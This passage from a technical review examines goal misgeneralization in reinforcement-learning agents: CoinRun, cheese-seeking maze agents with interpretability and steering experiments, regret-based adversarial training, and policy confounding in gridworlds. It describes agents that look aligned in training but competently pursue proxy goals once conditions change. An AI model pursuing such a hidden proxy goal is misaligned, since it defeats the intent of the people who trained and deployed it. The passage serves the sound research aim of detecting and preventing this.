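Let τ be a trajectory, the record of what happened in one episode. The definition compares two quantities:

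p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

The first sum runs over possible goals R and the second over possible devices d. The factor η is the probability we give each goal or device before seeing any behaviour, and p(τ | R) or p(τ | d) is the probability of this trajectory given that goal or device. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the changed environment is low and p_agt is, on average, larger than p_dev for its trajectories. The first sum also indicates which goal the policy seems to pursue, because a goal that explains the trajectory well contributes a larger term.

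Langosco and colleagues calculated both quantities in a 20-by-20 gridworld. They constructed the trajectories by rule instead of taking them from trained agents. In the table, a smaller negative logarithm means a better explanation.

| Behaviour | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
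| Has one memorised route and starts somewhere else | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal from any start, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

A policy that has memorised a destination still takes the shortest path when the goal is moved, but to the wrong cell. The formula classifies it as an agent, and since its reward is low, this is goal misgeneralization. If a policy has memorised a route instead, moving the start reveals the failure, because the policy moves at random away from that route. The formula classifies it as a device, so this is a capability failure.

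The device description is only narrowly ahead in that row, and it doesn't explain the behaviour well either. Fifty random choices among four moves have a negative log probability of 50 × ln 4, or 69.3, which is almost exactly the figure for the device, so by this formula the trajectory is effectively noise.

The calculation confirms that the formula sorts clear cases correctly, but it provides no evidence about CoinRun because the researchers did not calculate the two quantities there. They acknowledge that sensible prior probabilities for goals are hard to define and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. They base their claim that the CoinRun agents pursue the wrong goal on watching the agents play.

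### When a memorised constant leads to the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues say goal misgeneralization can occur only if training is varied enough to teach robust skills and a proxy goal matches the intended goal in training but differs from it later.

An agent can easily learn a proxy goal by memorising a fixed fact about its training environment. Going to where the coin has always been is the same as going to the coin until somebody moves it. Whether the agent pursues that proxy competently depends on the rest of the environment. The agents in the lava gridworld had no general skill to use once the layout changed, whereas the CoinRun agents could handle unfamiliar obstacles just as well when they were running past the coin.

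More varied obstacles therefore don't prevent this failure, and may make the failing agent more competent. The agents had 100,000 different levels to learn from, but the coin was at the end of every one. A few thousand levels that varied the coin's position made much more difference.

The kind of fact the policy memorises also matters. The coin's position determines where the agent should go, while gravity, for example, determines how it should move. An agent trained under only one level of gravity would probably mistime its jumps under another and land in the lava, even with the coin in its usual place, which would be a capability failure. By the definition above, memorising a constant leads to goal misgeneralization if the constant concerns the destination and the agent can still travel competently after it changes.

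An agent could meet both conditions and still learn to look for the coin. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy relies on simpler features or provides more frequent feedback.

### A goal or a reflex

A sceptic could describe "move right" as a reflex rather than a goal, because the CoinRun agent may simply press right and jump when something is in the way. The policy has no memory and chooses each move from a single image, so it need not represent a destination. Two observations support this reading. When the wall was permeable, the agents kept going after they had reached the end of the level, and one agent jumped against the right-hand wall forever.

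Langosco and colleagues reply that they use "goal" to describe behaviour. They write that their experiments do not show that the network searches internally for ways to reach an objective, and that goal misgeneralization can happen without such a search. On this view, we can say an agent has a goal if doing so predicts what it will do in new situations, and "it will get as far right as it can" does predict the agent's behaviour in thousands of unfamiliar levels.

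The reflex description predicts much the same behaviour as the agent description. The formal definition doesn't settle which is better either, because the result depends on which devices we allow. In the gridworld, a device could observe only the kind of cell in front of it. On open ground it got the same input at every step, so it could turn towards a distant goal only by chance, and the agent description was easily the better one.

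But under the formula, a gridworld policy that only ever moves right along an open row would count as a device. Describing it as a device means picking one of four moves for the input "empty cell", which takes ln 4, or about 1.4 nats. Describing it as an agent means picking one of up to 400 possible goal cells, which takes about 6 nats. The CoinRun agent also has to time its jumps and avoid enemies, and a device that did all this from the screen would need a much longer description. The agent description might therefore still be shorter for CoinRun, but the gridworld results don't show whether it is.

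*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) applies another test, which doesn't require a list of devices. It counts an outcome as intended if the agent changes its behaviour once that outcome is guaranteed. If I want milk and find some in the fridge, I no longer go to the shop. When the coin is right in front of it, a CoinRun agent trained with the coin at the end still heads for the end of the level, so it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places stops travelling to the end, so it did.

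According to the paper, a complete check would have to cover many combinations of outcomes, which isn't feasible in practice. The original game also ends the episode when the agent touches the coin, so a coin directly in the agent's path would stop both agents before they could behave differently. The coin would have to be slightly off the path, or the game would have to continue after the agent touches it.

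The same test casts doubt on "reach the end of the level" as the agent's goal. When the wall was permeable, the agents reached the end and did not change their behaviour. Hilton wrote that the agent is without doubt best described as trying to get to the end and not to the coin. There is good evidence that the agent is not trying to get to the coin, but its behaviour with the permeable wall fits "keep moving right" better than "get to the end".

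*Misgeneralization as a misnomer* raises a different objection, that good behaviour in training may come from a balance of several other drives, in which case there was never a single learned goal that then generalised badly. The CoinRun agents could be a mild example. If the difference from the invisible-coin baseline is real, they have a strong tendency to go right and a weak one to go to the coin, and describing them as having one wrong goal would leave out the second tendency.

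Brown and Young (2026) measured how consistent such tendencies are in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a certain colour and shape in mazes, some with one target object and others with two, one after the other. They then put each agent in new mazes with two objects, covering all 276 possible pairs, and recorded which object it reached first in each of 100 episodes per pair.

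Each agent's choices between two objects mostly fit a single ranking, although its training had not specified how to choose between them. Brown and Young gave every object one score for each agent, as in chess ratings, and used the scores to predict choices they had held back. In 89.73% of the pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, even when the second target did not share the preferred feature.

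This is evidence against the idea that agents behave at random outside training. It is weaker evidence that they have goals, because a policy that reflexively moves toward crosses more strongly than toward rings could also produce a consistent ranking. Unlike in CoinRun, no fixed direction led to the target in the mazes, so the agents had to find it on the screen.

The practical concern depends largely on how flexible the behaviour is. Langosco and colleagues consider goal misgeneralization potentially more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can use its skills to reach very bad states, while an incompetent one only causes accidents. A policy that can only hold right and jump has little scope for this, but one that could plan a detour to the wrong place would have more. CoinRun is a poor setting for telling these two policies apart, because running right is nearly always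 the way to get further right. A level where the only way forward began with a long walk to the left would be more informative. Mazes routinely require such detours, and adamShimi remarked that finding a corner of a maze seems considerably more complex than always moving right.

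## Mazes in which the cheese was always in one corner

In 2019, Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed using mazes to test for goal misgeneralization. An agent would learn to reach the end of small mazes, marked by a green arrow, and would then face a larger maze with the arrow away from the end. If it went competently to the arrow, its skill would have carried over but the goal of reaching the end would not.

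Langosco and colleagues modified Procgen's Maze game, in which a mouse looks for a piece of cheese, so that the cheese was in the top right corner of every training maze while the walls changed from maze to maze. The cheese was the intended goal, and its usual place was the proxy. When they then put the cheese in random places, the agent ignored it and went to the top right corner.

These mazes have no loops, so only one route leads from the start to the corner. The agent has to observe the walls to follow that route in an unfamiliar maze, so it has memorised only the destination. This makes the mazes a clearer case of goal misgeneralization than CoinRun.

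### Letting the cheese move a little

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the cheese at a random spot within a square region in that corner, ranging from 1 by 1 to 16 by 16 squares. The grid is 25 by 25, so a 5-by-5 region covers 4% of it and a 16-by-16 region covers 41%. The larger the region, the better the agents did when the cheese could be anywhere. But they kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising.

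The agent's habit of going to the corner is less surprising given how little it reduced the return in training. With a 5-by-5 region, the routes to the corner and to the cheese usually overlap for most of their length. Training also hardly penalised delay. The discount factor was 0.999, so each extra step reduced the value of the reward by 0.1%. An agent that went to the corner first and needed ten extra steps to get back to the cheese would lose only about 1% of its return.

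The exact square varied, but the cheese was within five squares of the corner in every training maze. A policy could still memorise this constant in its weights and look for the cheese only near the end.

The order of learning may matter too. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, a course project on the agent trained with the 5-by-5 region, suggests, as what it calls a wild guess, that the agent may first have learned to go to the corner and then begun to learn to go to the cheese. In this account, training ended once the agent found the cheese every time, before it had lost the old habit. More training on the same mazes would probably not have helped much, because the habit barely reduced the agent's reward there and so would hardly have been corrected. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, a long blog post on the same agent, also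 rejects the idea that the agent needed longer training.

### When the agent goes to the cheese

The same team published its results more formally in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023). They ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese was outside the training region and the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some point, which they call the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these.

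So this agent often uses the cheese's position, even when the cheese is outside the region where it was placed in training. This may be partly because some of the training mazes were small. In a 5-by-5 maze, the region covers the whole maze, so the cheese could be well away from the route to the corner. By contrast, Alex Turner, who supervised the project, found that the agent trained with the cheese in only one square never detoured to reach it, and the agent trained on a 2-by-2 region rarely did.

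Mini and colleagues then tried to predict from the maze whether the agent would reach the cheese. Using three distances, they predicted correctly in 82.4% of mazes. The most useful was the straight-line distance between the cheese and the corner, without which accuracy fell to 75.9%. The farther apart the two were, the less likely the agent was to reach the cheese. The other two were the distance from the decision square to the cheese, measured in steps and in a straight line. Leaving out either one lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point.

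Mini and colleagues found the same pattern in all 13 agents they analysed this way, with training regions from 3 by 3 to 15 by 15. They warn against reading much into the exact size of the effects. Even an agent that had found cheese all over a 15-by-15 region during training was less likely to go to the cheese when it was far from the corner.

The two-weight policy with w = 0.2 also combined reading and memorising, and it moved a fifth of the way to the new goal. The maze agent usually doesn't compromise like this. It either goes all the way to the cheese or heads for the corner, and how much the cheese influences it depends on where the cheese is. In some mazes it goes to neither. The team says in its blog post that it first dismissed these mazes as exceptions, but now thinks "cheese" and "corner" are too simple a description of the agent's goals.

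### Channels that track the cheese

A convolutional network arranges the numbers it computes, called activations, in grids called channels. Each channel is roughly a map of the image. About halfway through, the maze network has 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations, or 32,768 activations in all. Mini and colleagues found eleven of these channels in which the high activations moved with the cheese.

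Researchers tested whether the eleven channels affected behaviour by replacing their activations with those from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels seem to carry mainly the cheese's position, and some other information about the maze.

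The result was weaker when averaged over every open square in 30 mazes. The replacement changed the probabilities of the agent's moves by an average of 1.26% when the cheese position was random and 0.88% when it was the same. Replacing eleven randomly chosen channels changed them by 0.54% and 0.60%, respectively. The average includes many squares where the cheese and the corner lie in the same direction, which probably dilutes the effect.

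Mini and colleagues could also redirect the agent by changing a single activation. They picked a square in the maze, found the matching point in channel 55, and set the activation there to a high value. The agent often went to that square and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well for squares far from the route to the corner, just as the agent was less likely to go to real cheese far from the corner.

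They measured this control as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct move at each step towards the chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, this averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. The control was partial, since even with a probability of 0.695 at every step, the agent would have only a 2.6% chance of making ten correct moves in a row. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, which suggests that the network also tracks the cheese in ways the researchers had not found.

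### The pull of the corner

Mini and colleagues switched off much of the agent's response to the cheese. They recorded the activations at the start of a maze with and without the cheese, and subtracted the difference from the activations at every later step. The agent then mostly behaved as if there were no cheese and headed for the top right, the destination it had memorised.

Adding the difference instead of subtracting it had no effect. Peli Grietzer, a member of the team, suggested that a network that already detects the cheese gains nothing from a stronger signal that it is there.

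Turner looked for a similar way to control the agent's tendency to go to the corner. Grietzer had noticed that the agent was more likely to go to the top right when a path led all the way to the extreme corner of the grid, so Turner recorded the activations for a maze with such a path and for the same maze without it. Adding the difference drew the agent to the corner, even in some mazes where it had previously stopped short. Subtracting it had no effect, and Turner could not explain why.

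One possible explanation is that taking the difference between two runs of a network removes whatever is the same in both. In the two-weight policy, for example, the outputs for two goal positions differ by w(g₁ − g₂), because the bias b cancels out. If the preference for the corner comes largely from the weights, Turner's difference would contain only the network's response to the extra path, and subtracting it would leave that preference in place. The maze network is far from linear, so this is only a suggestion.

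*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* examines the last convolutional layer, where several channels signal a direction. When the activations in channel 121 have a high sum, the agent goes up. The paper compares 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the training region to 1,000 with the cheese elsewhere. In all of them, the agent is at a decision square and channel 121 has a high sum.

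| | Cheese in the training region | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's most likely move is up | 99.7% | 95.1% |
| The way to the cheese is up | 99.5% | 39.1% |
| The way to the corner, but not to the cheese, is up | 0.5% | 60.9% |

The rest of the network responds to the signal in much the same way whether the cheese is inside or outside the training region, but when it is outside, the signal usually points to the corner. The comparison is not entirely fair, because decision squares were closer to the cheese on average when the cheese was in the training region.

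Setting channel 121 to zero raised the share of mazes in which the agent found the cheese from 40% to 52%. This is good evidence that the channel makes the agent go up, but weaker evidence that the corner habit is stored in it. The cheese was in the bottom right corner of all these mazes, so going up was seldom useful, and weakening any tendency to go up would probably have helped.

A network can therefore detect the cheese and still send the agent past it. Anyone who concluded from channel 55 that the agent's goal was the cheese would have been wrong in more than a quarter of the mazes with a decision square.

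### How rare can the informative mazes be?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied how often the cheese has to be away from the corner in training before an agent learns to look for it. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible return on the true goal by more than a chosen amount. A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, and one with the cheese elsewhere is usually distinguishing. An exception is a maze where walls cut off the cheese, because every policy then gets zero return.

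Suppose a policy gets a return of 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 for missing it, and 50 of the 10,000 training mazes are distinguishing. The table compares three policies. Regret is again the best possible return minus the policy's return.

| Policy | Average return in training | Regret on its worst maze | Average return if every maze is distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 1 | 0 | 1 |
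| Finds the cheese in 70% of distinguishing mazes | 0.9985 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Always goes to the corner | 0.995 | 1 | 0 |

If ordinary training accepts any policy within 0.01 of the best average return, all three policies pass. Theorem 1, described earlier, covers this case because the share of distinguishing mazes, 0.005, is smaller than the tolerance, 0.01. With 200 distinguishing mazes instead of 50, the corner-seeking policy would average 0.98 and fail, but the policy with the 70% success rate would average 0.994 and still pass.

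Theorem 2 concerns a different training objective, called minimax expected regret. An adversary chooses the mix of levels on which the policy has the highest regret, and the policy is trained to minimise this worst-case regret. The adversary would give the corner-seeking policy only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, and the 70% policy only the mazes where it fails. Both policies would then have a regret of 1, however rare those mazes were in the original mix.

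The policy that always goes to the cheese has a regret of 0 on every mix. With a tolerance of 0.01, a policy therefore passes only if its regret is at most 0.01 on every mix the adversary could choose. The mazes the agent meets after training are one of these mixes if they come from the same space of possible levels, so a passing policy's average return on them must be within 0.01 of the best possible.

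This guarantee assumes a perfect adversary. If the adversary only finds mixes whose regret is within 0.05 of the highest, the guaranteed gap grows from 0.01 to 0.06. The theorem also assumes that the policy can observe the level. If the cheese were invisible and could be in either of two corners, no policy could have zero regret in both cases, and the guarantee would be weaker.

An adversary that picks the levels with the lowest return does not work. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this, in most settings about 80% of the corner mazes it collected were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary mazes with the cheese in the corner. The agents then failed even when the cheese was in its usual place. An adversary that selects levels with high regret does not favour unsolvable mazes, because no policy could do better on them and their regret is therefore zero.

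### Training with an adversary

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in the three tasks mentioned earlier, with cheese in a corner (the top left, in their version), cheese on a dish, and keys and chests. The share of distinguishing levels ranged from 0.001% to 10%, and they added runs with 0% and 100% for comparison. They compared three training methods:

- Domain randomization trains on new levels from the fixed mix.
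- Robust prioritised level replay (PLR) keeps a store of 4,096 levels with high estimated regret. It alternates between scoring newly generated levels and training the agent on stored ones.
- ACCEL does the same but also makes random changes to stored levels, such as adding or removing walls, and keeps the results that have high regret. In the main experiments, these changes never turned a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.

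Estimating regret requires knowing the best possible return in a level. The researchers either calculated it exactly or used the highest return the agent had achieved there.

In the corner mazes, the regret-based methods needed far fewer distinguishing levels than domain randomization. ACCEL with the exact calculation was robust in all three tasks at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels, down to one in 100,000. PLR with the estimate from experience was generally the least robust of the regret-based methods. Training with an adversary took about 80 minutes per run in the two cheese tasks, compared with 40 minutes for domain randomization.

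Longer training could not replace the adversary. By Theorem 1, it should help somewhat, because it brings the policy closer to the best average return and so reduces the tolerance. In the dish task, policies trained with domain randomization gradually stopped going wrong at a share of 0.1% when training continued past the usual 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps of domain randomization did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

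The results also depended on how prominent the proxy was. The agent's input encoded the dish six times and the cheese only once. When the researchers encoded the dish once as well, domain randomization became fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels. The 1% threshold they report for the dish task is therefore partly a result of encoding the dish six times.

Another experiment resembles the sweep by Langosco and colleagues, except that most training mazes still had the cheese exactly in the corner. In the rest, the cheese was somewhere in a larger region around the corner. When the cheese could be anywhere in the test mazes, domain randomization did badly for every region size, even when the region was the whole maze. Regret-based methods succeeded in some cases. Varying the cheese's position evidently does little if it varies in too few training mazes.

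### Where the adversary fails

The regret-based methods still need some source of levels in which the cheese is not in the corner. When ACCEL could move the cheese to a random place, it prevented the failure even if every maze in the original mix had the cheese in the corner.

ACCEL was the method that failed in keys and chests, because it estimated the best return from experience. The distinguishing levels had ten keys and only three chests, so the agent rarely achieved a high return by chance. If the agent has never done well in a level, the highest recorded return is low, and so is the estimated regret. The adversary then passes over the levels the agent most needs.

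A good average can also hide failures. For each training setting in the corner task, the researchers tested one policy on 122 copies of the same maze, each with the cheese in a different square. Policies from the more advanced methods generally found the cheese in more of these positions, but some still missed it in certain positions. A policy with minimal worst-case regret would not miss it in any of them, so these methods had not reached the objective that Theorem 2 describes.

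In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' approach, the designer doesn't need to know which proxy the agent might learn, but must be able to generate levels in which the proxy and the true goal require different behaviour. If a level generator can change only the walls, every maze available to the adversary will have the cheese in the corner.

The designer must also reward the agent correctly in the distinguishing levels. Suppose the designer rewarded the agent for reaching the top right corner, because the cheese was always there in ordinary mazes. That reward would be wrong in the distinguishing mazes, where the cheese is elsewhere. An agent that went to the cheese in these mazes would appear to have high regret, so the adversary would select these mazes more often, and training would teach the agent to ignore the cheese.

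## Gridworlds where the agent's own routine makes a variable redundant

In CoinRun and the cheese mazes, the designers kept the goal in one place. An agent can also make a variable predictable through its own behaviour. Once it settles into a routine, it meets only the situations that the routine leads to, where one variable may be predictable from another. The agent can then stop using the predictable one, even though it still changes from episode to episode.

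Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this policy confounding and illustrate it with an office robot that fetches coffee and makes copies. The robot normally takes a direct corridor to the coffee machine and enters the printer room only to make copies. When the corridor is blocked one day, it goes for coffee through the printer room and comes back with a copy.

The robot could have taken the detour in training but never did. Suau and colleagues therefore call the missing skill out-of-trajectory generalisation, the ability to cope with routes that the training environment allows but the agent rarely or never takes. A wet floor would be a different problem, because the robot could not have met one in training.

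### The Frozen T-Maze

In the paper's main example, the agent starts at the left of a small maze and sees a green or purple signal, whose colour shows which of two goals at the far end is correct. The agent gets 1 point for reaching the correct goal, loses 1 point for reaching the other, and loses 0.1 points for each step. It can always observe its location, but the signal appears only at the start. The network's input includes a stack of recent observations, so the agent can still use the signal further along the maze.

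Each goal has several shortest routes. Suppose the agent settles on a route along the top when the signal is green and one along the bottom when it is purple. The two routes don't overlap, so after the first move the agent's location reveals what the signal was. The agent can then forget the colour and still reach the right goal every time by following the path it is on.

A test of this added ice to the middle of the maze, which made the agent slip from the top path to the bottom one or vice versa. Slipping had the same effect as moving down twice or up twice, which the agent could have done in the original maze. After slipping to the bottom path, an agent that remembered a green signal would go back up, while one that relied on its location would carry on to the purple goal.

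Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO, repeated the experiment ten times, and regularly tested the agents in the original maze and the icy one. The return rose in both mazes at first. As the agents settled on their preferred routes, it stayed high in the original maze but fell in the icy one. Before step costs, an agent that always finds the right goal earns 1, and one that picks a goal at random averages 0. An agent that slips every time and relies entirely on its location would earn −1.

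A counterfactual test confirmed that the agents had learned to use the signal late in the maze and then lost the ability. The researchers switched the signal's colour in the stored observations, left everything else unchanged, and measured how much the agent's move probabilities changed. Before training, the switch had almost no effect. After 10,000 steps, it had a large effect at the top right of the maze, near the end of the route. By 100,000 steps, that effect had disappeared, and the signal mattered only at the start.

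### Observing and intervening

The theory in *Bad Habits* starts from state representations. A representation, written Φ, keeps some of the variables that the agent has observed and drops the rest. It is Markov if the variables it keeps predict the reward and their own next values as well as the full set would, in every state and for every action:

R(s, a) = R(Φ(s), a)  and  P(Φ(s′) | s, a) = P(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a)

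Here s is the full state, a is the action and s′ is the next state. In the Frozen T-Maze, the smallest Markov representation consists of the original signal and the current location.

A looser condition requires these equations to hold only in the states that a particular policy π visits, and only for the actions it takes there. Suau and colleagues call such a representation π-Markov. Under the settled routine, location alone is enough after the first move. In an extreme case, a policy that never leaves the start needs no variables at all, because nothing changes in the states it visits.

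Policy confounding is a gap between what we observe when the agent follows its policy and what would happen if we intervened. Whenever the settled agent arrives at the green goal it earns 1, because it goes there only after a green signal. If we put the agent at the green goal ourselves, whatever the signal was, it might earn 1 or −1. Causal inference marks such an intervention with the do-operator. A representation is confounded by a policy if, for some state and action,

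R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the same kind of gap appears in the prediction of the next state. The policy is the confounder because it determines both where the agent goes and which signals it has seen when it gets there.

The paper's main theorem shows that any π-Markov representation must be confounded if it leaves out a variable that a minimal Markov representation needs. The proof is by contradiction. If the representation were not confounded, its predictions would also hold in states that the policy never visits, so it would be Markov. This contradicts the assumption that the minimal Markov representation needs the missing variable.

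A routine can also make an irrelevant variable useful. If the agent always takes the same route through a deterministic maze, it can choose every move from a clock alone. Suau and colleagues explain the role of the timer in the Sonic experiment this way.

The theory shows that an agent can stop using the signal without losing any reward, but it doesn't show that a neural network will do so. The researchers suggest that the network forgets the connection between the signal and the later moves because, late in training, nearly all its data come from the same few routes, and nothing in those data penalises the forgetting. A lookup table with a separate entry for every history would not have this problem, because updating one entry leaves the others unchanged.

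An agent can drop a variable it observes directly, as well as one it has to remember. In a third gridworld, Diversion, the agent sees its column and row at every step, and its best route stays in the top row. Once it settles on that route, the row is a constant input, like the goal in the two-weight policy. When a diversion sign forced PPO agents into the bottom row, they did badly there too.

### The key in the corridor

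*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) studies a corridor called Key2Door, with locations numbered 0 to 6, a key at the left end and a door at the right end. The agent observes its location and whether it has the key, and it can move left or right. It earns 1 point for reaching the door with the key and nothing for reaching it without, and it loses 0.01 points with each step. In the 2023 version, the agent could not observe whether it had the key, so it had to remember where it had been.

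In training, the agent always starts at location 2. It goes left to fetch the key and then right to the door, so it passes through location 2 both with and without the key and has to check whether it has it. Once its policy has settled, the agent reaches locations 3 to 6 only when it has the key, so it can go right from there without checking. In the test, it starts at location 6 without the key. An agent that has learned to go right without checking tries the door instead of going back for the key.

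Whether agents develop the habit depends on how the training algorithm scores actions. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO make each action the agent tried more or less likely in proportion to its score. The score can be the Q-value, which is the expected return after taking that action in that state. More often it is the advantage, which is the Q-value minus V, the average return expected from that state. Researchers usually subtract V to make the updates less noisy, but Suau argues that this also helps prevent policy confounding.

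If the network estimates V from the location alone, V at location 6 is an average over visits with and without the key. An agent that moves at random has the key on 83.2% of those visits, and V is 0.695. As the policy improves, the agent almost always has the key there, and V rises to 0.994. The table shows the scores for moving right.

| At location 6 | Q-value | Advantage, random policy | Advantage, improved policy |
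|---|---|---|---|
| With the key | 1 | 0.305 | 0.006 |
| Without the key | 0 | −0.695 | −0.994 |

Trying the door without the key has a Q-value of 0, which makes the policy update zero, so an agent trained on Q-values learns nothing directly from this mistake. An agent trained on advantages becomes much less likely to repeat it, and routine successes, which carry little information, no longer change its policy much.

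### Why rare mistakes count for more

Suau proves a general version of this. The advantage of a state-action pair, meaning a particular action in a particular state, is

A(s, a) = (1 − p) · (Q(s, a) − Q̃)

Here p is the pair's share of all pairs with the same representation, and Q̃ is the average Q-value of the other pairs. The formula comes from subtracting V, the weighted average p·Q + (1 − p)·Q̃, from Q. Under the random policy, moving right with the key has a share of 0.832 × 0.5 = 0.416, so the factor 1 − p is 0.584. For moving right without the key, the share is 0.084 and the factor is 0.916.

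The factor is never more than 1, so the advantage gives rare pairs more relative weight by shrinking the updates from common ones. It cannot give any weight to a pair that never occurs in the data.

With unlimited data, training on Q-values and training on advantages would give the same update, because V does not depend on the action and its effects on the different actions cancel out on average. In a finite batch they may not cancel. In ten independent visits to location 6 under the random policy, there is a 16% chance that the agent has the key every time, and this chance grows as the policy improves. When this happens, training on Q-values strongly reinforces going right at location 6, with no counterexample in the batch. With advantages close to 0.006, the same batch barely changes the policy.

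The experiments fit this account. Suau trained agents on either Q-values or advantages in Key2Door, the Frozen T-Maze and Diversion, using PPO and a simpler method, REINFORCE, with ten runs each. With PPO, both kinds of agent learned the training tasks, but only those trained on advantages also did well when forced off their usual routes. REINFORCE gave similar results. Increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 or 1,024 helped agents trained on Q-values in Key2Door and Diversion but had little effect in the Frozen T-Maze.

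The PPO agents in *Bad Habits* failed even though PPO normally uses advantages. A likely reason is that many implementations rescale the advantages in each batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which makes a batch of tiny advantages large again. When Suau added this step in Key2Door, the agents failed the test. The 2023 experiments used Stable-Baselines3, whose version of PPO rescales advantages by default.

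The Frozen T-Maze result may have another explanation. Agents trained on advantages kept using the signal throughout the maze, but they also kept varying their routes to each goal, so their location didn't reveal the signal and they still needed it. Key2Door is better evidence for the theorem because it has only one best route and these agents still took account of the key.

The theorem also assumes that the Q-values come at least partly from returns the agent received. Those returns depend on whether it had the key, even if the network's estimate of V does not. If the network estimated the Q-values too, both estimates could ignore the key. Suau claims only that advantages can reduce policy confounding, not that they guarantee the agent will learn the right variables.

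### Giving the agent more varied experience

The other remedies are meant to keep unusual situations in the training data. PPO is on-policy, so it learns only from what the current policy does. DQN is off-policy and learns from a replay buffer, a store of past experience that includes moves by earlier, less settled policies. Suau and colleagues compared the two and also tried adding random moves, much as Machado and colleagues did with sticky actions in Atari games. The table shows how the agents performed when the test forced them off their usual routes.

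| Training | Frozen T-Maze | Key2Door | Diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Got worse | Got worse | Got worse |
| PPO, 20% of moves replaced by random ones | Did well | Failed | Improved |
| DQN, large buffer | Did well | Did well | Did well |
| DQN, small buffer | Got worse | Got worse | Got worse |
| DQN, small buffer, 10% random moves throughout | Did well | Failed | Improved |

DQN with a large buffer scored slightly lower in the tests than in training, but Suau and colleagues attribute this to the test routes taking more steps.

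The large buffer held 100,000 experiences and the small one 10,000. Training in the Frozen T-Maze lasted 100,000 steps, so the large buffer kept every experience, including the random moves the agent made early on. A longer run would eventually overwrite those early moves. The exact sizes are uncertain, because the plots in Suau's doctoral thesis label the buffers 20,000 and 200.

Random moves probably failed in Key2Door because they rarely take the agent far from its route. In the 2025 corridor, if a random choice between left and right replaced 20% of the agent's moves, an agent heading for the key would go the wrong way 10% of the time. It would have to do so four times in a row to get straight from location 2 to location 6 without the key, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000. More noise would make this more likely, but too much noise changes which policy is best, and random moves can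 be dangerous on a real machine.

Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2026), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, take the agent further from its routine. Their method, Explore-Go, begins each training episode with a random number of exploratory steps. It excludes those steps from the main agent's training data and treats wherever the agent ends up as the start of the episode. In Key2Door, this would probably put the agent near the door without the key fairly often, although they did not test this.

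One experiment used a cross-shaped grid in which the agent had to reach the centre from one of the four arms. Each of the four training tasks had its own starting arm and background colour, so along the best routes the agent could choose its direction from the colour alone. A PPO agent learned all four tasks but failed when the background was white. An agent trained with Explore-Go saw each colour in every arm and also coped with the white background. A habit formed on familiar routes can therefore cause failures in a new environment too.

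More exploration during training can make an agent do worse in new layouts. In the Four Rooms gridworld, Weltevrede and colleagues compared Explore-Go with a version of DQN that kept exploring throughout training. That version tried more of the possible moves but did worse in new layouts. Its estimates of future reward were also less accurate, probably because it often visited places without following its own policy from there to see how well it would do.

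### How this differs from a fact fixed by the designer

However much the CoinRun agents explored during training, they could not have found a coin in a different place. In the Frozen T-Maze, both signals occur throughout training and the agent can cross from one path to the other at any time, but it stops visiting the informative situations.

A designer who looks only for facts that never change will miss this problem, because the signal itself varies. Its link to location stays the same only while the agent keeps to its routine. To find that link, the designer has to examine the states the agent visits late in training. Testing during training also helps, because the PPO agents performed better off their usual routes before their behaviour had fully settled, so an earlier copy of the policy may be more robust than the final one.

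An agent that slips on the ice and then walks directly to the wrong goal may be showing goal misgeneralization. It may also, as in CoinRun, have only a reflex, because a fixed move for each location would produce the same behaviour.

It is also unclear how common policy confounding is outside these gridworlds. Suau and colleagues designed them to expose the problem and leave open how widespread it is in realistic settings. The advantage experiments used the same three environments, and Suau draws no conclusions about more complex environments from those experiments. Explore-Go improved results in a three-dimensional labyrinth with camera images, but this does not show that policy confounding caused the ordinary agent's failures there.

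Suau and colleagues also cite earlier work by Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, in which well-trained agents in simulated-robot tasks did badly when they started from states outside their usual trajectories. Suau's team interprets this as a simple form of policy confounding, in which the agents rely on features that occur together only in their usual postures. However, an agent that uses every relevant variable could also fail from an unusual posture because it never learned to recover from it. Changing one variable at a time, as the team did with the signal in the Frozen T-Maze, would help distinguish these explanations.

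## Robot arms that reach for where the object used to be

Robot arms that learn from human demonstrations can memorise an object's position, much as the maze agents memorised the corner. Many of these arms are controlled by vision-language-action models (VLAs), networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions.

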